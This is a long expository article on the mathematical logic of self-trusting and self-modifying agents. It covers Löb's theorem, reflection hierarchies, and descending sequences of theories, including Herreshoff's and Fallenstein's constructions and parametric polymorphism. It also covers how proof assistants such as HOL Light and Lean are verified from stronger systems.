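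Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the sequence that starts from 4, the number of steps has more than a hundred million digits. The proof replaces the base in each term with ω, so the terms 4, 26 and 41 become the ordinals ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. An endless sequence would therefore give an infinite descent among the ordinals below ε₀, which is impossible.

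PA can prove for each starting number that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every number. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general statement. If T is PA, an agent at level 1 has uniform reflection for PA and can go from "PA proves each case" to "every case is true", while an agent at level 0 cannot. Suppose achieving the goal requires a program that computes Goodstein sequences and must finish on any input. The agent at level 1 can prove that the program always finishes and so approve it. If it hands over to a successor at level 0, the successor cannot approve the same program. Similar losses occur at every finite level, because an agent at level n + 1 can prove induction up to the ordinal ε_n and an agent at level n cannot.

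The levels add uniform reflection. If they added only consistency statements or local reflection, no agent at any level would prove Goodstein's theorem. Theories built from PA in those ways prove only what PA proves with the help of true Pi-1 sentences, and that does not include Goodstein's theorem. PA proves that the theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, which says that PA is consistent with every true Pi-1 sentence. Suppose PA plus some true Pi-1 sentence π proved Goodstein's theorem. Then PA + π would prove that PA is consistent with π. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

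An agent that starts at a high enough finite level would wear out its hardware long before it ran out of generations, and few practical goals depend on Goodstein's theorem. A more serious problem than these limits is that the hierarchy requires the same drop in level for every change, however small. An agent that wants to fix a one-line bug in its own code has to replace itself with an agent that believes less mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid this kind of forced change.

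Besides the Vingean principle, which the hierarchy satisfies, they set two other requirements. The *tiling principle* is that an agent should be able to approve successors of its own kind. The hierarchy fails this because the successor must always be weaker. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property seldom tiles in isolation. An argument that the property will persist relies on other features of the agent that must also persist, so one usually has to examine the whole design. The *naturalistic principle* is that an agent should regard itself as part of the world. For example, it should not treat a proof it checked itself differently from the same proof checked by an external machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the chain of successors continues forever without any agent falling below a fixed strength, but both rely on peculiar theories.

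### Four failures of trust

Weaver, drawing partly on examples in their paper, describes four situations in which an agent should be able to act but cannot justify doing so. In each, a machine M reasons in a system S and is allowed to perform an action once it has established a certain sentence A.

The first concerns *naturalistic trust*. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S and searches for a proof of A. When the assistant reports success, M can prove that S proves A, but it can't infer A without a soundness axiom. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

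*Reflective trust* involves no assistant. M finds a short proof that S proves A, and perhaps even a method certain to generate S's proof of A. But that proof may be astronomically long, in which case M never gets to act.

Changing M's permissions solves both problems. Whenever A would permit an action, "S proves A" now permits it too. M can then act on "S proves A" even though it still doesn't believe A.

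This is not enough for *reflectively coherent trust*. Suppose M needs the general statement "for every n, A(n)" in order to act, but has proved only that for every n, S proves A(n). The amended rule would let M act on "S proves that A(n) holds for every n", but M hasn't proved this either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether one could design S so that whenever it proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)".

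Weaver shows that no consistent S of the relevant kind has this property. Let A(n) say that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. The following argument can be carried out in S for any number n. If n is not the code of such a proof, a calculation confirms this, so S proves A(n). If n is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves that for every n, S proves A(n). If S had the desired property, it would also prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is its own consistency. Unlike in the first two cases, the length of proofs is not the obstacle here, and M may be unable to establish the general statement however long it works.

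Weaver learned of the last problem, *disjunctive trust*, from Cameron Freer. Suppose M's rule accepts any of A, "S proves A", "S proves that S proves A", and so on to any depth. M might prove "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. Intuitively, either half justifies the action, but the rule doesn't accept the disjunction or anything M can derive from it.

A self-referential standard meant to cover all depths at once accepts every action. Under this standard, an action is acceptable if it achieves the goal or if S proves that it is acceptable. For any action b, S therefore proves "if S proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable", and by Löb's theorem S proves that b is acceptable, even if b is the worst action available. Ignoring the provability predicates when deciding what to permit also fails. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 =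 1. Deleting the predicates turns this true statement into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's own solution replaces provability with a notion of assertibility and changes the logic.

### Why something has to run out

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to argue that an agent is in a sense right to refuse this kind of trust. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem. When asked for the proof, she says that her thesis adviser told her the theorem, and that her adviser reasons in the same system as she does and never states a theorem without a proof. The adviser's proof is that her own adviser told her, and so on. The past is infinite in the story, and every adviser has made sure that the previous one reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

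If a theory could trust others of equal strength, 0 = 1 could be a theorem for every adviser in an endless chain, each accepting it because the one before did. To rule this out, something has to decrease from each adviser to the one before, so that the chain ends with an adviser who proved the statement without relying on another. In the hierarchy of theories, mathematical strength decreases.

Weaver's amended rule gives a different example, in which logical strength stays the same. Suppose a theorem prover that reasons in PA displays a sentence along with the number of layers of "it is provable that" between the prover and an actual proof. If the number is 1584, a second PA prover that relies on the first can display the sentence only with 1585 or more. An agent that follows the amended rule can't use a prover that leaves out the number, because the agent can then prove only that the sentence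 is provable at *some* depth, and the rule requires a specific depth.

According to the post, Yudkowsky's likely answer was that infinitely long histories do not occur in reality. The post responds that PA and ZFC can describe such histories using ordinary mathematics, so a scheme of trust that went wrong there would allow someone to derive a contradiction.

A commenter pointed out that the advisers' difficulty is easy to solve if each adviser only has to trust earlier ones. The first adviser proves things, and each later one has an axiom that the previous adviser is sound. This sequence can continue forever, with each adviser a level higher in the hierarchy than the last. An agent that builds successors has to trust agents that don't exist yet, so each successor is lower in the same hierarchy than its builder.

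As Weaver notes, building a successor also demands more than accepting a theorem, because the parent has to endorse in advance every judgment the successor might make, not just one report of a proof. One could avoid this by letting the successor think but not act, which reduces it to the theorem-proving assistant of the first example. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

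### An argument from ordinals alone

The finite chains so far depend on giving agents theories from one particular hierarchy. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, derives a similar limit from what the agents know, whatever theories they use. In his thought experiment, each agent is alone in an empty room and is told to list, forever, all the facts it knows in a certain language. Alexander assumes that everything the agent lists is true, that the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and that a machine could generate the list.

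The argument uses a simplified version of Kleene's ordinal notations. A program is an ordinal notation if all its outputs are ordinal notations, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for. A program with no outputs stands for 0, one that prints only a notation for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation.

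Suppose agent X knows agent Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. From the code, X can write a program P that outputs exactly the programs Y would list as ordinal notations. Since Y is truthful, X knows without running P that all its outputs are ordinal notations, and hence that P is one too. By definition, P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those Y can name, which is Y's rank. So X knows a notation for Y's rank, and X's own rank must be higher.

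It follows that no infinite sequence of agents exists in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. The agents need to understand very little about ordinals for this, only the axiom that a program whose outputs are all notations is itself a notation. The proof doesn't use Gödel's diagonal lemma. Letting Y be X itself also gives William Reinhardt's earlier result that no such agent knows both its own code and its own truthfulness, since it would have to outrank itself. An agent that knows its code can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful.

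*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) considers an apparent conflict with constructions such as Visser's endlessly descending hierarchy of truth predicates. According to Alexander, those constructions work only for weaker languages, not for agents that understand a notion as strong as "ordinal notation", which no formula of arithmetic can define.

Alexander calls the rank a measure of intelligence, and in 2019 presented the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. That conclusion seems too strong. The rank measures one kind of mathematical knowledge, not how long an agent takes to reach it. Alexander accepts that a successor of lower rank could be much faster than its creator and better at solving practical problems, and most people who worry about an intelligence explosion mean that sort of ability. The theorem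 also applies only to a creator that *knows* its successor to be truthful. A creator with only good evidence of this can build a successor of any rank.

Within those terms, the result is hard to avoid. Choosing a successor at random doesn't help if the creator knows that the outcome will be truthful, because it then knows this of every successor it might produce, and each ranks below it. Letting the successor learn from the world after its creation doesn't help either, because at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and one could tell the creator what they were.

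Alexander does find a loophole when agents collaborate. Two agents could each write part of a successor and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor, but neither knows its full code, so the theorem does not apply. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, under which no line of organisms reproduces forever without an occasional cross between two parents. But if a single agent built both collaborators, and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor still ranks below that agent.

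## Whether trust can be passed down forever without loss

An agent in the hierarchy of theories can build successors only at lower levels, so every line of successors ends. Alexander's theorem gives the same result for any agents that know that their successors are truthful about ordinal notations. But an agent may need to trust its successor only about a narrower set of statements, such as those of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves that the next is sound and none is weaker than PA.

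### Each theory asserts the soundness of the next

The simplest attempt makes the trust an axiom. Let Tₙ be PA plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". This definition is circular, because T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and so on without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition.

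No theory in the sequence asserts its own soundness, so Gödel's second theorem does not apply directly. All the theories are inconsistent anyway. Let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves I.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves I, and in particular it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Each Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by its axiom for the formula 0 = 1.
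4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem PA proves I, and since PA is sound, I is true.

The argument uses very little of the trust in the axioms. It needs only that each theory proves the next one consistent and that PA can prove they all do. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the general theorem, which Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found independently. It states that if a program lists consistent extensions Tₙ of PA, then PA does not prove "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". So an endless chain of trust is possible only if PA cannot prove that the trust continues forever.

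*Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries the same idea with a descending series of truth predicates, like the one Visser studied in 1989. The series resembles Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences each stating that all the later ones are untrue. The post argues that one can use the truth predicates to prove soundness at each level, which brings back the inconsistent sequence above. Visser's series is consistent, but it has only the T-schema, which is too weak for such a soundness proof.

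### Herreshoff's conditional axioms

Marcello Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". In his version, Tₙ is PA plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by calculation, so Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, as in the naive sequence. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for *every* n, because that would prove ZF consistent. PA therefore cannot carry out step 3 of the argument above for all n at once, and the contradiction no longer follows.

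The condition must concern something PA cannot settle. Suppose we used "n is not the code of a proof in PA of Con(PA)" instead. If PA is consistent, this holds for every n by Gödel's second theorem, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, each Tₙ proves every statement, including the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that every Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, and all the theories are inconsistent again.

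With Herreshoff's condition, the theories are consistent if ZF is. The proof begins inside ZF by supposing that ZF is inconsistent and letting n be the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. The condition holds for n − 1, so Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus uniform reflection for PA. Tₙ₋₂ has two rounds of reflection, and T₀ has n rounds. ZF proves that every theory obtained from PA by finitely many rounds of reflection is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

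Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Its proof of a contradiction can be checked in ZF, so ZF proves that T₀ is inconsistent and therefore that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. So T₀ is consistent. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory proves no false Pi-1 sentence, so T₁ is consistent. The same argument shows that T₂ and every later theory are consistent.

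Each theory in this sequence still proves slightly less than the one before, since Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But every Tₙ includes all finite rounds of uniform reflection over PA, because infinitely many theories follow it and each proves uniform reflection for the next. A line of agents using these theories would therefore never lose Goodstein's theorem, unlike agents at the bottom of the hierarchy.

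### A false theorem that no theory establishes

Herreshoff's theories also prove that ZF is inconsistent, so they prove something false if ZF is consistent. Let J be the sentence "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves J. Each Tₙ then proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves the inconsistency of ZF. Now suppose, working in Tₙ, that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) holds, so the trust axiom applies, and whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. ZF is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption, so Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. This reasoning works for every n, so PA proves "if PA proves J, then J", and by Löb's theorem PA proves J.

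An agent using T₀ would conclude that a program searching for contradictions in ZF eventually halts. If the agent's goal required the program to halt, the agent could start the program and wait forever.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's consistency proof helps explain how the error arises. It uses a truth predicate for arithmetic, as in the theory CT. Suppose T₀ proves something false. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so the first false line of the proof must be a trust axiom. A trust axiom of T₀ is false only if ψ(0) holds and T₁ proves something false. The false theorem of T₁ similarly requires a false theorem of T₂, and so on. Each false theorem depends on another one further down, so the error doesn't start in any theory in the sequence. The same was true of the thesis advisers in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*.

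Visser had published a very similar sequence 25 years earlier, in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988). Each theory in it includes reflection for the next, and Visser called such hierarchies "thoroughly ungrounded". Ascending hierarchies develop through continued reflection on what one already accepts, but descending ones "rest on presumption". Łełyk and Walsh give a version of Visser's proof with the same condition about ZF, and note that the resulting theories are not 1-consistent.

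### Sound theories that assert only consistency

At MIRI's workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence without this defect. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines Tₙ as PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", with ψ now referring to ZFC. The consistency proof is nearly the same as for Herreshoff's theories. Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, every added axiom is true, so all the theories are sound.

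The derivation of the false theorem no longer works. It required Tₙ to accept "ZF is inconsistent" because Tₙ₊₁ proves it. "ZF is inconsistent" is a Sigma-1 sentence, which states that some number passes a mechanical check. A consistent theory can prove false sentences of this kind. But consistency guarantees that the Pi-1 sentences Tₙ₊₁ proves are true, and Tₙ can prove this.

This is enough for agents whose goals are Pi-1 sentences. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation happens before any time t, then "the world is not destroyed before time t" can be checked mechanically for each t. The parent needs to trust its successor only about sentences of the form "if action b takes place, the world is never destroyed", which are also Pi-1. A goal with a fixed deadline also works, because a finite calculation settles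 whether the agent met it, but a goal such as "build a bridge eventually" does not work.

The successors lose very little strength. Each Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, so the ordinals that measure their strength never increase along the sequence. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA. The assumption that ZFC is consistent is also stronger than necessary. With "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀" as the condition, the theories are consistent if PA remains consistent after any finite number of rounds of adding consistency statements.

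Logicians already knew that such a sequence exists. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could list theories that each prove the next one consistent, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that it could, even when the theories are sound.

### The limit at 2-consistency

Consistency is the weakest property a parent might want to prove about its successor's theory. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Pi-n sentence. Equivalently, all the Sigma-n and Pi-(n+1) sentences it proves are true. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

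The proof works for theories much weaker than PA, but it is simplest to consider extensions of PA. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists extensions of PA, the first of which is 2-consistent, and each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent". Reason in PA + DS:

1. Take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of the kind DS describes, and remove T₀ from it. Let D be the sentence "each theory in the remaining list proves that the next is 2-consistent".
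2. D is a true Pi-2 sentence, because it states that for every n there is a proof of a certain kind.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ + D is consistent.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. T₀ + D therefore proves DS, with the shortened list as its example.
5. T₀ includes PA, so PA + DS is consistent.

PA + DS proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore refutes DS, and no such sequence exists.

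This proof does not work for 1-consistency, because a 1-consistent theory has to be consistent only with true Pi-1 sentences, and D is Pi-2. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent. The nth theory states that a certain fragment of PA has a proof, with code p, of a false Sigma-1 sentence, and that reflection can be repeated p − n times over a weak base theory. Each theory thus has one round of reflection fewer than the one before. The rounds never run out, because for any particular n a calculation shows that no proof with a code up to n has a false Sigma-1 conclusion, so p must be greater than n. The fragment has no such proof, so the theories are unsound, but they prove no false Pi-2 sentences.

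A construction by Łełyk and Walsh removes even this unsoundness. Their program starts each Tₙ with the axioms of a sound theory T. For each Sigma-1 sentence that a certain stronger theory proves with a code up to n, it then searches for a number that makes the sentence true. Once all these searches succeed, it adds the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent" to Tₙ. The stronger theory proves only true Sigma-1 sentences, so every search succeeds and every Tₙ gets its axiom. These axioms are true, so the theories are sound.

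A program can check Herreshoff's condition by calculation, but checking this one requires a search that ends only if the sentence is true. A similar construction for 2-consistency would have to confirm true Sigma-2 sentences, such as "from some point on, this program prints only zeros", and no program can do that in general.

### Sequences that no program can list

The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could list such a sequence of 2-consistent theories. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how each theory refers to the next.

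- **By its axioms.** A formula may define which sentences are axioms of Tₙ₊₁, and Tₙ then proves that the theory with those axioms is 2-consistent. Some Pi-1 formula defines a sequence that works, but no Sigma-1 formula does.
- **By a description of its program.** A formula may instead define the code of a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ₊₁. Some Pi-2 formula works, but no Sigma-2 formula does. This excludes every sequence of programs that a machine with a halting oracle could compute.
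- **By the program itself.** Tₙ may prove that the particular program for Tₙ₊₁ lists a 2-consistent theory, without using the formula that defines the sequence. Again no Sigma-2 formula works, provided each theory also proves that the sequence has a next member.

The last case is the closest to an agent that has read its successor's code. The first case is of little use to such an agent. The agent could prove that whatever theory fits a certain Pi-1 description is 2-consistent, but it might have to carry out infinitely many checks to confirm that its successor's axioms fit the description.

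For still stronger kinds of trust, even complicated definitions do not help, because Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about Pi-1-1-sound theories rules out every endless sequence, whether or not a program can list it. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) extends the result to some theories whose axioms no machine can recognise, as long as the axioms have a Sigma-1-1 definition.

### What a chain of sound agents can trust

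If the first agent is a program and its surroundings are computable, a program can also list the theories that its successors use. The theorems then determine how much each agent in an endless chain can prove about the next, if all their theories are sound:

| The agent proves that its successor's theory is | Kind of goal this covers | Endless chain of sound theories |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | Pi-1: "the reactor never overheats" | possible |
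| 1-consistent | also Pi-2: "every request eventually gets an answer" | possible |
| 2-consistent | also Sigma-2: "from some day on, the reactor never overheats" | impossible |

Agents with goals in the first two rows can therefore build successors forever, using theories that are all sound and at least as strong as PA. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* argues that a chain of successors must end because each system has to be weaker than the one that trusts it. That argument is correct for 2-consistency, but not for consistency or 1-consistency.

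The impossibility theorem in the last row concerns trust in all Sigma-2 sentences at once. An agent with one fixed goal and a short list of actions needs to trust its successor about only a few sentences, and the theorem does not rule out this narrower trust.

The theorem explains why Herreshoff's theories are unsound. Uniform reflection for the next theory includes its 2-consistency, so each of Herreshoff's theories proves that the next is 2-consistent. The theorem applies to the sequence starting from any Tₙ, so none of these theories can be 2-consistent. Replacing ψ with another condition might avoid the false claim about ZF, but in any computable sequence where each theory proves uniform reflection for the next, every theory proves some false Sigma-2 sentence.

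### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also found a construction in which every generation uses exactly the same theory, called *parametric polymorphism*. It adds a new constant κ (kappa) to the language of PA. The constant stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The theory, PA_κ, consists of the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain κ, and one further axiom for each formula φ(x, κ):

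> If κ > 0, then for every x, if PA_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

PA_κ thus refers to its own proofs, but a proof that a statement holds for κ only lets one conclude that it holds for κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not apply because the conclusion differs from the sentence proved.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA_κ proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent has to prove that building it is safe for κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, the successor will start one step later and act only on a proof that its action is safe for the next κ steps. By the axiom, the agent can conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the agent also checks that the single step of building the successor is safe, it has shown safety for all κ steps. The successor can approve its own successor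 by the same argument, and this can continue forever.

The theory is sound for every value of κ, which one can prove by induction:

- **κ = 0.** The condition "κ > 0" is false, so all the new axioms are true. The axioms of PA are true as well.
- **From κ = n to κ = n + 1.** Suppose all the axioms are true when κ = n. Logic preserves truth, so every theorem of PA_κ is also true when κ = n. Now let κ be n + 1. If PA_κ proves φ(x, κ), the corresponding axiom claims that φ(x, n) is true. But φ(x, κ) is a theorem, so it is true when κ = n, which is exactly this claim.

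Proofs in PA_κ use κ only as a symbol, so the value of κ does not affect what PA_κ proves. All the axioms are therefore true whatever number κ stands for. If PA_κ proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps. CT can formalise this proof with its truth predicate, but PA_κ cannot. The designers can therefore know that the agents are safe forever, while the agents can prove only that they are safe for κ steps.

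The theorems on descending sequences do not rule this out, because PA_κ does not prove its own consistency or 2-consistency. It proves only that these hold if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0. In fact, any sentence of ordinary arithmetic that PA_κ proves is already a theorem of PA. Replacing κ by 0 throughout the proof turns each new axiom into a trivial theorem of PA and leaves the conclusion unchanged, since the conclusion does not mention κ.

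Fixing a value for κ restores the ordinary hierarchy. The theory PA_κ + (κ = 3) proves uniform reflection for PA_κ + (κ = 2), and so on down to PA_κ + (κ = 0), which has the same arithmetical theorems as PA. If κ is fixed at n, trust can be passed down for only n generations. The agents avoid fixing a value by proving a statement that holds for every value of κ.

PA_κ also avoids some of the losses in the hierarchy. PA proves that it can prove each case of Goodstein's theorem, so PA_κ proves "if κ > 0, then Goodstein's theorem is true". Agents in every generation can therefore rely on the theorem when showing that an action is safe for κ steps, because the case κ = 0 requires no proof.

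The construction has several drawbacks. It is unclear what κ would mean to an agent, or what it would be for an agent to believe PA_κ. The soundness proof also needs the starting theory to be true of the natural numbers, so one cannot replace PA with a theory that is merely consistent. (A later variant, model polymorphism, adapts the idea to higher-order logic.)

The agent's goal must also divide into steps. Suppose the goal is to build a bridge at some unspecified time, and the successor proves that an action will achieve this. The parent can conclude only that κ = 0 or the action will achieve the goal. It cannot rule out κ = 0, in which case it has no proof that the bridge will ever be built, so it cannot approve the successor.

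## How proof assistants are verified from stronger systems

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a working variant of parametric polymorphism for a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Researchers have also used one proof assistant to verify another, and sometimes to verify itself. Because of Gödel's second theorem, each verification either covers a weakened version of the system or assumes something the system cannot prove.

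### The logic and the program

People could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are generally too many steps to do so without a computer. Computers have now checked proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem.

Proof assistants are large programs, but in many of them only a small part, the kernel, determines what counts as a theorem. The other parts can search for proofs by any method, and mistakes in them do no harm as long as the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

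Trusting a kernel means believing that its logic is consistent and that its code follows that logic. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, reports errors of both kinds in HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic. The logic of early versions had a faulty rule for defining constants. There were also bugs in the code, which sometimes failed to rename variables. For example, "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of the natural numbers, so x can be replaced by any number. But replacing x with y without first renaming the original y gives "there is a y different from y", which is false.

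Gödel's second theorem limits only what a system can prove about its own logic. A system T may well be able to prove that a program accepts a text only if the text is a proof in T, since this is an ordinary statement about a program.

### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light, one member of the family, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Harrison used HOL Light itself to verify a detailed model of this kernel, and proved two results:

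- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

HOL's types start from a type with two truth values and a type of "individuals". For any types A and B, there is also a type of functions from A to B. Under the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, we can suppose that there is just one, and then every type is finite. All the types together then fit inside a single infinite set. Full HOL can supply such a set, so it can build a model of HOL without the axiom.

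With the axiom of infinity, HOL has a type as large as the set of natural numbers, one as large as the set of all subsets of that set, one as large as the set of all subsets of that one, and so on. HOL cannot prove that there is a set large enough to contain them all. Harrison's extra axiom is that such a set exists. ZF set theory proves this axiom, so few mathematicians would doubt it.

The result about the weakened system still covers most of what worried Harrison. Almost all the bugs in the code of HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

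A bug in HOL Light could have let through a faulty proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this one proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code.

Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions, and he had translated the code into logic by hand. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules, generated a working kernel in the programming language CakeML, and proved that the kernel follows the rules of the logic. Kumar's 2016 dissertation combined this work with a verified compiler for CakeML, which extends the guarantee from the source code towards the program that runs. The consistency result in *Self-Formalisation* is still conditional. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, if HOL contains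 a model of set theory, it contains a model of HOL.

### Reflection as a software tool

Fallenstein and Kumar used these results to prove local reflection for HOL, under an added assumption. They distinguish *inner HOL*, the object theory, from *outer HOL*, the metatheory. Given a sentence φ, their software proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. It works as follows:

1. By the earlier soundness theorem, anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL.
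2. The software constructs a particular model, in which numbers, functions and defined objects are copies of those in outer HOL.
3. It goes through φ piece by piece and proves that φ is true in this model exactly if φ holds in outer HOL.
4. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds.

The software can do this even for a false φ, because reflection is only a conditional. It also handles uniform reflection.

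The model requires a very large set, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type in outer HOL has the size of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This size is uncountable, and one cannot reach it by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sentence φ may not mention this type, because the model cannot contain a copy of the whole collection of sets it is built from.

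One example of a self-modifying agent is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. A simple design accepts a new version if it keeps the same replacement mechanism and comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. The designers then need reflection only once, to show that proofs accepted by this mechanism can be trusted.

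A more flexible system would also allow new replacement mechanisms, provided that someone proves the whole new version safe. That proof may need reflection to cover later versions. But inner HOL cannot use the assumption that justified reflection in outer HOL. If we add one inaccessible cardinal to inner HOL, outer HOL needs two, and so on. This is the usual hierarchy of theories, where a theory's level is the number of inaccessible cardinals it assumes.

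Model polymorphism makes this number a variable, t. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The initial system installs v only if inner HOL proves "for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)". Outer HOL then concludes by reflection that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 of them. Installing v is itself one update, so the initial system is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 inaccessible cardinals. This has the same form as the statement required for v, because the extra cardinal needed for reflection is matched by the extra update. Later versions can therefore repeat the argument.

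As with parametric polymorphism, the designers must accept stronger assumptions than the systems they build use. To conclude that the initial system is safe for every number of updates t, they must accept that enough inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. One inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study. They automated the reflection proofs but left building a self-modifying system to future work.

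Their paper also describes two older proof assistants that treat reflection differently. Nuprl's reflection rule has numbered levels, and using the rule at one level requires a proof that uses it only at lower levels. This turns Turing's progression into a rule of inference. Milawa can replace its entire proof checker, but only after proving that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. The change therefore adds speed or convenience, but no new theorems.

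### Universes in Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are based on type theories in which types themselves have types. A type of all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction, so both systems arrange types in levels called *universes*. In Lean, the type of natural numbers belongs to Type 0, Type 0 belongs to Type 1, and so on through all the finite levels. A definition can leave its level as a variable, which gets a value each time the definition is used. This avoids one difficulty Kripke found in Tarski's levels, where a speaker had to choose a level in advance.

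Universes in type theory play much the same role as inaccessible cardinals in set theory. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean is consistent if, for every finite n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so only finitely many inaccessible cardinals are needed to justify it.

Even Lean's lowest universes are strong. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), Carneiro proves the consistency of ZF using two of them and the law of excluded middle, without the axiom of choice. Logicians had expected that without choice the theory would be much weaker than ZF. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make the comparison with set theory more exact by proving that Lean and ZFC with the corresponding inaccessible cardinals have the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers.

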